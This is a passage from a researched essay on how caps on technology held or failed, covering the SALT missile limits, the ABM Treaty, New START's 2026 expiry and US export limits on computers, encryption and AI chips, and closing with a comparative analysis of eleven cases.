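American negotiators proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with on-site inspections, but not on producing them. This would have let the United States keep making a weapon it had already tested while preventing the Soviet Union from testing one. A member of the American delegation told the broadcaster WGBH that the delegates had asked Washington for permission to add a production ban and were refused. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, believed the White House had insisted on inspections because it knew Moscow would reject them. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk, he recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were very smart to suggest banning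 something only the Americans had.

Inspections were probably unnecessary. Another Arms Control Wonk article argues that the United States could have monitored a ban on flight tests from outside the Soviet Union, as an official advisory committee told Nixon at the time. Without flight tests, a country would have had little reason to trust that its MIRVs would work.

Kissinger later gave his reasons in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay for Time. He wrote that MIRV was the only new strategic weapon with funding during the Vietnam War, and that the administration doubted Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American silos. He also wrote that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban. The delegation member's account casts some doubt on this, since senior Soviet officials told him they thought their government would have accepted a test ban. Kieninger's *Diverting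 the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* calls the decision a mistake, because Nixon and Kissinger gambled on an American lead and misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would catch up.

### More warheads on the same launchers

A limit on launchers controls only the first term in this equation:

warheads = launchers × warheads per launcher

Norris and Cochran estimated both countries' forces year by year in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1989*. The table gives only their missile figures, with the numbers of Soviet launchers rounded.

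| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | US warheads per launcher | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads | Soviet warheads per launcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1.0 | 1,270 | 1,247 | 1.0 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2.4 | 2,050 | 2,005 | 1.0 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 4.1 | 2,400 | 3,674 | 1.5 |
| 1985 | 1,668 | 7,870 | 4.7 | 2,380 | 9,292 | 3.9 |

The Soviet launcher count rose after 1972 mainly because the agreement let each side finish launchers already under construction. The Soviet total also includes tubes on some old submarines that the agreement did not count.

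With bombers included, the American total rose from 7,873 warheads in 1972 to 11,974 in 1985, and the Soviet total from 2,573 to 10,012. These estimates assume that Soviet missiles carried as many warheads as they could. The Pentagon published lower figures, but they also rose, from 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads in mid-1972 to 9,000 and 7,000 at the start of 1981.

MIRV is an example of substitution because both countries expanded in a way the agreement allowed. But the freeze did not cause the American programme, which predated it, and the United States had chosen to keep its number of launchers constant since 1967. The 1972 briefing notes openly predicted that MIRV would roughly double the number of warheads on American ICBMs, to about 2,100. By 1975 those missiles carried 2,144.

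MIRV also made a surprise attack more tempting. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker uses up at least one missile for each silo it destroys, but a missile with ten warheads can destroy several silos. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, quotes an American warning that the Soviet Union could destroy the US ICBM force with as few as 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs. If each carried ten warheads, that would be 2,100 warheads, or about two for each of the 1,054 American silos. The warning left out American submarines and bombers, which Podvig notes could still have destroyed more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy by value.

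### How SALT II tried to limit quality

In 1974 President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings, including one for MIRVed weapons. President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. The American Presidency Project's text of the treaty sets out four limits, each covering a subset of the weapons counted under the one before.

| What counted | Limit for each side |
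| --- | --- |
| ICBM and SLBM launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 from 1981 |
| MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| MIRVed missiles only | 1,200 |
| MIRVed ICBMs only | 820 |

Since satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, the treaty counted missiles by type. If a country had ever flight-tested a type with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if it carried only one warhead. A similar rule applied to launchers, and the Soviet Union agreed to count every silo in two of its missile fields as MIRVed, whatever missile was inside.

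The treaty also limited the number of warheads on each type of missile to the most that its owner had already tested on it, such as ten for the Soviet SS-18. It also banned tests that simulated releasing more. This was the first of these agreements to restrict warheads per launcher.

Each side could test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be a light one. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing types in any of these ways:

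- it had a different number of stages or a different type of fuel (solid or liquid);
- its length, diameter or launch weight differed by more than 5 percent;
- its throw-weight, the combined weight of its warheads, the device that released them and any decoys, differed by more than 5 percent.

The new type also had to stay almost the same after its 25th test flight. The treaty replaced the 1972 rule on silos with a 32 percent limit on increases in volume, equivalent to making a silo 15 percent wider without deepening it.

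These rules on quality were fairly modest. Carter's government had first proposed banning all new ICBMs. Ralph Earle, the last chief American negotiator, later called the restriction on new types "a gesture". The treaty did not limit accuracy, which mattered most for attacks on silos.

The US Senate never ratified SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Both governments said they would comply anyway, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. There is good evidence that the limit on MIRVed missiles affected what the United States did. In 1985 it took the submarine *Sam Rayburn* out of service to stay within the limit, and at the end of that year the United States had 550 MIRVed ICBMs and 648 MIRVed SLBMs, a total of 1,198 against a limit of 1,200.

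According to Norris and Cochran, the Soviet Union was equally close to its limit on MIRVed ICBMs, with 818 of the 820 allowed. The number of Soviet ICBM warheads increased from 2,363 in 1977 to 6,420 in 1984, then hardly changed for the rest of the decade. The treaty probably contributed to this levelling off, though the Soviet programme may also have reached its planned size. The number of warheads on Soviet submarines kept increasing.

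### Was the SS-25 a new missile?

In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a missile the Americans called the SS-24 and declared it to be its one new type. A few months later it began testing another, the SS-25, which carried a single warhead and travelled on a truck. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) describes the dispute that followed. The Soviet government said the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The US arms control agency replied that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference.

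Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, answered that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. He could have been right about the direction of both errors, but each estimate would have had to be wrong by a factor of about 1.2 for the true difference to be 5 percent. The Soviet Union also refused to publish the specifications that would have settled the dispute.

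The Americans therefore had to work out the missile's weight by tracking test flights and intercepting the data that missiles radioed to the ground. Soviet engineers encrypted much of this data, especially for the SS-25. SALT II banned encryption only when it impeded verification, and American officials conceded that deciding whether it did was a "judgment call". Earle suspected that the Soviets had encrypted more after the United States made clear it would not ratify the treaty.

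The SS-25 was probably a new type. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, a Russian institute, listed the SS-24 and SS-25 as two new types in a later review of Russian nuclear forces, without suggesting that this was controversial. Yet the SS-25 was less threatening than many missiles the treaty clearly allowed. It had one warhead, and its mobility made it harder to destroy in a surprise attack.

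Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the SS-25 missile an "unquestionable violation" in October 1985, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*. Two months later Reagan accused the Soviet Union of nine treaty violations but said the United States would keep observing SALT II beyond its planned expiry at the end of the year. In 1986 he announced that the United States would exceed the treaty's numerical limits, citing the SS-25 and the encryption.

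### Why both sides capped missile defences

Missile defences can be threatening because each side relies on being able to retaliate. If one country builds interceptors, its rival may fear that too few of its own missiles would survive a surprise attack and get past them, and so build more missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) gives this reasoning, and the treaty's preamble says that limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons.

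In December 1970, the Soviet Union proposed an agreement on missile defences alone, which would have let it continue modernising its missiles, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Nixon and Arms Control*. The United States insisted on limiting Soviet launchers as well.

The ABM Treaty (1972; text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) allowed each country two sites, one to protect its capital and one to protect a group of ICBM silos. Each site could have up to 100 interceptors. Even if all 100 at one site had worked perfectly, they could have stopped only about one in 40 of the warheads on American missiles in 1972. The treaty also banned interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead, so neither side could use MIRVs to get around the limit.

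A country might have built a small legal site and then expanded it quickly into a national defence. To prevent this, the negotiators limited the large radars that such a defence would need, which took years to build and were easy to see. Outside a few permitted uses, the most powerful type could not exceed a value of three million for

average power in watts × antenna area in square metres

The treaty went further than SALT I by banning the development and testing, as well as the deployment, of any defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Both countries could still improve fixed systems on land.

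In 1974 the two countries reduced the limit to one site each. According to records published by the National Security Archive, Congress had refused to pay for a site at Washington, so the Americans gave up little. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose its missile field at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but Congress soon closed that site. The United States had then chosen to have no interceptors, so the ceiling of 100 did not constrain it.

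It is hard to tell whether the treaty achieved its larger aim of slowing the buildup of offensive weapons. Offensive warheads multiplied after 1972 even though neither side had much of a defence to overcome, but they might have increased faster if both had built national defences.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the broad interpretation

Under the treaty, new radars for early warning of a missile attack had to stand on the edge of a country and face outward, because a radar deep inside the country could also help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, facing across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. In the *Letter to the President from Senate on Soviet Arms Control Violations*, a group of US senators called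 it a battle-management radar for missile defence.

In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and his government agreed to dismantle it. The focus on large radars had worked well, since the Americans found this one years before it could operate, but getting the admission took another six years.

The American challenge concerned the treaty's meaning. In 1983 Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which included work on lasers and weapons in space. In October 1985 his administration adopted a "broad interpretation" of the treaty that would permit tests of such systems. The administration relied on Agreed Statement D, a side agreement that the two countries would discuss specific limits on defences based on "other physical principles" if either created them.

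Supporters argued that the main treaty covered only the technology of 1972: interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. On this reading, a country could develop and test a space laser and would need an agreement only before deploying it. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* said the text was at best ambiguous and clearly treated advanced technologies differently from traditional ones. It also criticised the stricter reading for preventing engineers from testing space-based rockets in realistic conditions. This complaint is some of the best evidence that the ban held back work people wanted to do.

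The stricter reading fits the text better. The treaty defines an ABM system by its purpose, to counter strategic missiles, and describes it as "currently consisting of" the three components. The word "currently" suggests the definition also covers later inventions. The ban on developing space-based systems has no exception for new technology. Agreed Statement D still has a use on this reading, because it covers new kinds of fixed, land-based defence, which countries were allowed to develop. Reagan's administration defended the broad reading but said it would keep its programme within the stricter one, and Clinton's administration formally abandoned the broad reading in 1993.

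The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002. Construction began at a site in Alaska within days, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

### From launchers to warheads, and the end of New START

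The START treaty of 1991 limited warheads as well as launchers, and on-site inspections helped make this possible. Each side was allowed up to 1,600 missiles and bombers in total and up to 6,000 warheads. By FAS's count, the United States started with 10,563 countable warheads and the Soviet Union with 10,271, so both had to cut more than 40 percent. The counting rules undercounted bomber weapons. Each of the 290 American B-52s without cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry.

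New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, lowered the limits to 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to NTI's *Russia Missile Overview*. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a shared limit on these weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

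When those six months ended in August, Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue. Russia had offered to keep the old limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. Russian officials blame the United States for the failure. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, told the state news agency Sputnik that the United States wanted to be free to use its capacity for a rapid build-up.

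That capacity comes largely from MIRV. The American Minuteman III originally carried up to three warheads and now carries one, so the United States could add warheads without building more launchers. Russia also has missiles that could carry more warheads than they do now.

There have been small signs of renewed interest in limits. On 16 November 2026 the US ambassador to NATO said a new treaty covering all the nuclear powers was possible, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. That month Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, as Blinova (2026) reported in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*. The agreement was a statement of principle and set no limits.

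It is unclear whether either country has exceeded the old limits since February. Inspections stopped in 2020, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, including data exchanges. Satellites can still count silos and submarines, as they could in 1972, but not the warheads inside the missiles.

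## Export limits on computer speed and encryption

An export limit caps only the foreign buyer, unlike the missile treaties, which capped both sides. The United States has restricted the speed of the computers its companies may sell to countries such as China and Russia, the strength of the encryption they could sell abroad and, since 2022, the power of the AI chips they may sell to China. Americans could buy all of these freely. The target country does not have to agree to the limit, and may exceed it if it can build the technology itself or buy it elsewhere. Most of these limits required a licence for sales above the stated level, so officials could still approve a sale.

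A one-sided cap aims to keep a rival some years behind. When a technology improves steadily,

gap in years = doublings between the best machine and the limit × years per doubling

If the fastest American computer is 16 times as fast as the export limit, and speeds double every 18 months, a foreign buyer is four doublings, or six years, behind. A government can keep the gap at six years by raising the limit as fast as computers improve. If it leaves the limit unchanged, the gap grows, but the limit soon covers ordinary office machines. This calculation assumes that the buyer has no other supplier and cannot combine several legal machines. Both assumptions became doubtful in the 1990s.

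### How the computer limit rose a thousandfold

Export control was fairly simple when there were only a few supercomputers and American firms made almost all of them. From 1949 Western governments coordinated their restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the other main manufacturer, agreed on rules for selling supercomputers.

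The US government measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces how the limit changed. The first two figures in the table below are the general US definition of a high-performance computer. The rest are the levels above which a civilian buyer in China or Russia needed a licence.

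| Date set or announced | Limit, MTOPS |
| --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Military buyers in these countries faced a lower limit, 2,000 MTOPS under the 1995 policy, until the government merged the two limits in August 2000. The 2002 limit was 974 times the 1992 limit, or nearly ten doublings in ten years.

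Ordinary computers were improving almost as quickly. A typical new desktop in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the speed that defined a high-performance computer in 1992. Under the 1995 policy, many of these desktops would have needed a licence before a Chinese office could buy one. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them instead, though the appendix did not represent the main panel's views.

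In *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart looked for a level at which export controls could still work. They found that the government could not effectively control exports of some computers. Their study formed much of the basis for the limits President Bill Clinton announced in October 1995.

The follow-up, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), tested the three premises on which the policy depended: that some important military problems required fast computers, that some countries of concern could work on those problems, and that the computers had features that made control possible. A useful limit therefore has to be above the speed of machines that nobody can control and below the speed that the military work requires.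 If widely available machines become fast enough for that work, no useful limit is possible.

Congress was less willing to let the limit rise. A 1997 law required the president to justify each increase by reporting on foreign supplies of such computers, their military uses and the effect on national security. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful measure existed, but kept them because the law required it.

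The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS followed a letter from an industry coalition, and the president's report predicted that servers of about that speed would be widely available by early 2002. GAO checked the ten companies named in the report and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server (*Export Controls*, 2002). Defense officials told GAO that the new level was based on the market and the government's ability to control sales rather than on military uses. Yet computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

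The United States also acted alone, which it could do because CoCom had ended in 1994 and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, left licensing decisions to each member. Other members kept their limit at 28,000 MTOPS, so American companies could now sell much faster machines without a licence than their foreign competitors could.

### How clusters got around the limit

The limit applied to single machines, but a buyer could link many of them into a cluster and divide a calculation among them. Roughly,

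useful speed = number of machines × speed of each × share not lost to coordination

Suppose a laboratory buys 20 computers of 5,000 MTOPS each, far below the August 2000 export limit of 28,000. Together they provide 100,000 MTOPS in theory. Even if they lose half of that while waiting for one another, the laboratory has 50,000 MTOPS, nearly twice the limit.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because builders could cluster readily available parts into fast computers, and had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS this way. One Indian facility that the US government had blacklisted over weapons concerns was advertising its own cluster design. Lawrence Livermore, the American weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

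Clusters were imperfect substitutes for single high-performance computers. They work well when each computer can handle its part of a problem independently, but poorly when the computers must constantly exchange results. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. In an October 2001 analysis, the Defense Department concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. The State Department nevertheless thought clusters had made effective control impossible. Both departments could have been partly right, since a cluster might serve some weapons designers well but be nearly useless to others.

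### The new measure and its limits

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations per second on numbers that may contain fractions. The new measure counted only high-precision operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, explains in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that MTOPS also counted simpler operations, which cheap chips performed in large numbers for sound and video. Counting these could make machines with such chips look twice as useful for science as they were.

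The new formula multiplied a computer's speed by 0.9 if it used vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and by 0.3 if it did not. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). An ordinary machine could therefore run at 2.5 teraflops, three times the 0.83 allowed for the specialised vector machines that mattered most to the military.

The government chose 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters had already reached comparable speeds. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had not documented how they arrived at the figure. At that threshold, 28 of the 29 computers the government had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence.

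The new limit had to rise as well.

| Date | Limit, WT | Reason given for the increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2006 | 0.75 | Chinese clusters |
| June 2011 | 1.5 | To release older computers |
| July 2012 | 3 | Commercial processors with eight cores |
| September 2017 | 16 | |
| March 2023 | 70 | Ordinary servers close to the old limit |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) is the source for the reason given for the 2012 increase. The same rule removed a control on fault-tolerant computers, which keep working when a part fails, because this once specialised military feature had become common. The limit rose again in 2014, and it was 12.5 WT before the rise to 16 WT that WorldECR (2017) reported.

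By 2022 the limit was 29 WT, and a server with 32 of the latest processors, which banks and hospitals wanted for their databases, was likely to exceed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the limit to 70 WT in *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), expecting this to leave enough room for "a few years' growth". It also expected no change in the number of licence applications, because the increase only kept pace with the technology. By then the rule was meant to keep buyers some distance behind the leaders rather than at a fixed capability.

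### Did the computer limits slow anyone down?

There is some evidence that export limits held back the Soviet bloc's technology. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that the bloc's collapse confirmed how poor that technology was. But central planning also held back Soviet industries that needed no Western parts, so CoCom's limits were probably only part of the cause.

Russian and Chinese weapons institutes also made efforts to get American computers. After the United States refused several exports to Russia for nuclear work, a Russian nuclear weapons centre obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules. Russia moved them to a civilian centre in 1999, after two years of negotiations. In 1997 a Chinese military research institute in Changsha acquired a Sun Microsystems computer through a Hong Kong distributor and had to return it. These institutes evidently could not get equally good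 machines as easily elsewhere. A US government study in 2001 concluded that computers with an effective speed of 10,000 MTOPS or more would help Chinese designers fill gaps in their nuclear weapons programme.

Enforcement was weak. American officials were supposed to visit exported computers and check how people were using them, but China did not allow visits until 1998 and then controlled the schedule. By January 2002, about 700 checks were outstanding, some of them on computers that were no longer fast enough to be worth controlling.

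In 2010 a Chinese military university in Changsha built Tianhe-1A, then the world's fastest supercomputer, using thousands of American processors. In 2015 the US government blocked sales of Intel chips for its successor, Tianhe-2. The next year China took first place again with Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors. The export limits probably delayed some weapons laboratories in the 1980s and 1990s, but they did not stop China from catching up in raw speed. The 2015 refusal may even have encouraged China to rely on its own chips.

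### The 40-bit limit on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so

number of possible keys = 2^(length in bits)

Each extra bit doubles the work for an attacker who tries every key. Going from 40 bits to 56 multiplies the work by 2^16, or 65,536.

The US government restricted exports of strong encryption as it did weapons, because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export certain programs with keys of up to 40 bits. Americans could use keys of any length, so Netscape offered a web browser with 128-bit keys in the US and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days, using computers he already had access to.

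The government began allowing exports of 56-bit encryption at the end of 1996, at first only if companies promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. Many of these products used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted in the 1970s. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed how weak DES had become by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and searched about a quarter of the possible keys before finding the right one. The table shows how long a full search would take at that speed.

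| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^20 years |

A fixed limit on key length provides less protection every year as computers get faster. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so if an attacker's computers doubled in speed every 18 months, the limit would have needed to rise by one bit every 18 months to keep messages equally secure.

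Foreign programmers did not need American permission to use longer keys. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, many of them with strong encryption. Books were exempt from the export rules, so supporters of the American program PGP printed its source code and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. In January 2000 the government relented and let companies export retail encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

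The limit held back ordinary users, who mostly accepted whatever encryption came with their browser. It was much less likely to stop a foreign government or a careful criminal, who had a reason to look for something better. The export-grade encryption also outlasted the limit. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported it and that attackers could trick some modern browsers, including those of Americans, into using it.

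### AI chips designed to fit under the limit

In October 2022 the US government set a new limit, this time on individual chips for artificial intelligence. It gave each chip a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition addressed the old problem of clusters. Developers train large AI models on thousands of linked chips, and slow links leave chips idle while they wait for data.

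The restriction covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by slowing only the links. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower links, and later did the same with its newer H100. Nvidia was designing to the limit, as navies had done when they built cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons.

| Chip | Score | Link speed, gigabytes a second | Licence needed under the 2022 rule? | Licence needed under the 2023 rule? |
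| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

In October 2023 the government dropped the condition on link speed and added limits on performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that companies could not avoid the limits by selling more of a smaller chip. Some chips now needed a licence if they scored 2,400 or more, and others if they scored 1,600 or more and their density was high enough. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368 and stayed below the density limit for chips of that score. Its fast links and large amount of fast memory made it good at running finished AI models, though it was slow at training them.

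In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well, and a few months later it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25 percent. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 put this into practice by letting officials approve, case by case, sales to China of chips that scored below 21,000 and whose memory transferred less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the original limit of 4,800.

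Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the shortage of advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money, which suggests the controls were hindering it. But in December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model comparable to leading American ones, which it had trained on 2,048 of the H800 chips that the first rule had allowed. Its engineers had worked out how to move data between chips while the chips were still calculating, which reduced the effect of the slow links.

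The limits also gave Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei more customers at home. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip even after the United States had agreed to allow its sale.

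## What made the caps hold or fail

The seven cases contain eleven rules or policies. In the table below, an asterisk marks those that nobody seems to have intended as a freeze on the technology's performance.

| What was limited | Measure | Who enforced it | How long it lasted | Did the technology stagnate? | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokugawa guns* | Licences and registers | Shogunate, lords and villages | 1607–1868, unevenly | The firing mechanism did, but workmanship improved | Foreign warships revived demand, and the domains rearmed |
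| Tokugawa lords' ships | 500 koku of cargo | Shogunate | 1635–1853 | Warships probably did, merchant ships did not | The shogunate repealed it after Perry arrived |
| Ming state voyages* | None (the court stopped paying) | Court officials | From 1435 | The largest ships probably did | Nobody revived the voyages |
| Ming private trade* | Permits, and from 1500 the number of masts | Court and coastal officials | 1371–1567 | No | The court legalised much of the trade |
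| Amish technology* | Ownership, location and outside connections | Each congregation | About a century for some rules | No | Still in force, with many changes |
| Warships | Tons per ship and per navy, size of guns | The parties themselves | 1922–1936 for totals, 1939 for ship size | Battleship size mostly did, carriers did not | Japan left, then war began |
| Nuclear tests | 150 kilotons per test | The parties themselves | Since 1976 | Testing of large designs did, accuracy and smaller weapons did not | Still in force, though neither side now tests |
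| Nuclear missiles* | Silos and submarine tubes | The parties themselves | 1972–1986, with successors until 2026 | No | The US exceeded the limits in 1986, and the last successor expired |
| Missile defences | Interceptors, sites and radar power | The parties themselves | 1972–2002 | Space-based and mobile systems largely did | The US withdrew |
| Exported computers* | Operations per second | US government, with allies | Since 1992 in this form | No | Still in force at a far higher level |
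| Exported encryption | Length of key | US government | 1992–2000 | No | The US dropped the limit for most retail products |

In six of the eleven cases, any freeze in the technology was mostly a side effect of the rule. Ming officials wanted to save money and control trade, Amish churches want to protect their communities, and the missile negotiators of 1972 expected both sides to modernise.

### Keeping a limit and achieving its aim

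Countries can obey a limit without achieving its purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to their launcher ceilings through the 1970s but greatly increased their number of warheads. They probably also obeyed the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, but still developed new types of warhead.

Rulers can also get what they want without limiting the technology. In 1610 the shogunate forbade villagers to use bows, spears or guns in disputes over land and water, and threatened to kill everyone in any village that disobeyed. Enomoto describes villages that owned hundreds of weapons but avoided fighting one another for fear of the government's response. The shogunate largely got the peace it wanted between villages, although villagers kept their guns.

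Some agreements have several aims. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes between disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side, and argues that Nixon's government combined these purposes in the ABM Treaty. Whether the treaty worked depends on which purpose it is judged by, since defences stayed small but offensive weapons multiplied.

### Testing six explanations

**A single enforcer.** The Tokugawa shogunate could punish a lord who built too large a ship, and its limit lasted 218 years. Enforcement also seems to matter for treaties. Hoffman and colleagues, cited in *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, found that treaties outside trade and finance often miss their intended outcomes, and that adding enforcement mechanisms is the main way to improve them.

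But the Ming court was also a single authority, and it could not stop its own coastal officials from joining the smugglers. The US government controlled its export licences but not foreign programmers. States that limit each other's weapons have no higher authority above them, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that they generally rely on reciprocity instead. The 150-kiloton limit has lasted 50 years on that basis. It may matter more whether the enforcers benefit from enforcement. Tokugawa lords wanted order in their own villages, whereas a Ming harbour official could make money by ignoring smuggling.

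**Caps may hold when a country has no outside rival.** Japan fits this explanation well, because the shogunate dropped its ship limit within months of Perry's arrival. The treaties count against it, since each party's main rival was another party. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence and security website, found that arms control is possible in both tense and calmer times. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, according to New Books Network, argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can help adversaries reach agreement.

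Caps were more likely to fail when a serious rival was outside them. After Japan left the naval treaties, the remaining parties raised the battleship limit, and foreign encryption programs undermined the 40-bit limit on encryption. But when France and Italy stayed out of the 1930 limits on cruisers and destroyers, the other three navies still accepted the limits, partly because the escalator clause let them exceed the limits if necessary.

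Of the measures used in these cases, key length is probably the closest to the real capability, since it determines how long an attacker needs to try every key. Yet the limit on exported encryption lasted the shortest time of any cap in the table. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites such export controls as a cautionary example of poor regulation, and points out that encryption algorithms are immaterial, run on general-purpose hardware and have many legitimate uses.

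Launchers, by contrast, were a poor measure of destructive power, but the launcher limits lasted much longer because satellites could count silos. An easily checked measure seems to do more to keep people within a limit than one that closely tracks the capability, though a close measure probably helps the limit achieve its aim.

**Caps may hold when there is little to gain from breaking them.** The United States had no plans for more launchers in 1972, and Congress soon closed the only American missile-defence site. Limits like these are easy to obey, but they also change little. The Tokugawa ship limit counts against this explanation, because it held even though a western lord with a large fleet might have overthrown the government.

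The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It also complains that Washington is reluctant to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The cases partly support this. Reagan kept observing SALT II for months after accusing the Soviet Union of breaking it. But Washington also spent much of the 1980s complaining about Soviet nuclear tests that were probably legal. And the Soviet Union stopped just short of the SALT II limit on land-based missiles with multiple warheads, although it must have considered those missiles critical.

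**Exemptions that relieve pressure.** The shogunate exempted merchant ships, Amish churches let members hire cars, and piracy declined after the Ming court legalised much of the private trade. The naval treaties' exemptions, however, let competitors build up in the exempt classes, as Japan did with its overarmed torpedo boats. The negotiators of the nuclear test limit left no such exemption for peaceful explosions. Exemptions seem to work best when they go to people the rule-maker isn't worried about.

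Regular revision can help a rule last. Amish congregations reaffirm their rules twice a year and have adapted them for generations. But revision can also weaken a rule until it restricts very little, as when the US government raised its computer limit nearly a thousandfold in ten years. An expiry date is even riskier. New START expired with nothing to replace it, whereas the 1974 test treaty renews automatically and the ABM Treaty had no end date.

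### When inspection reveals too much

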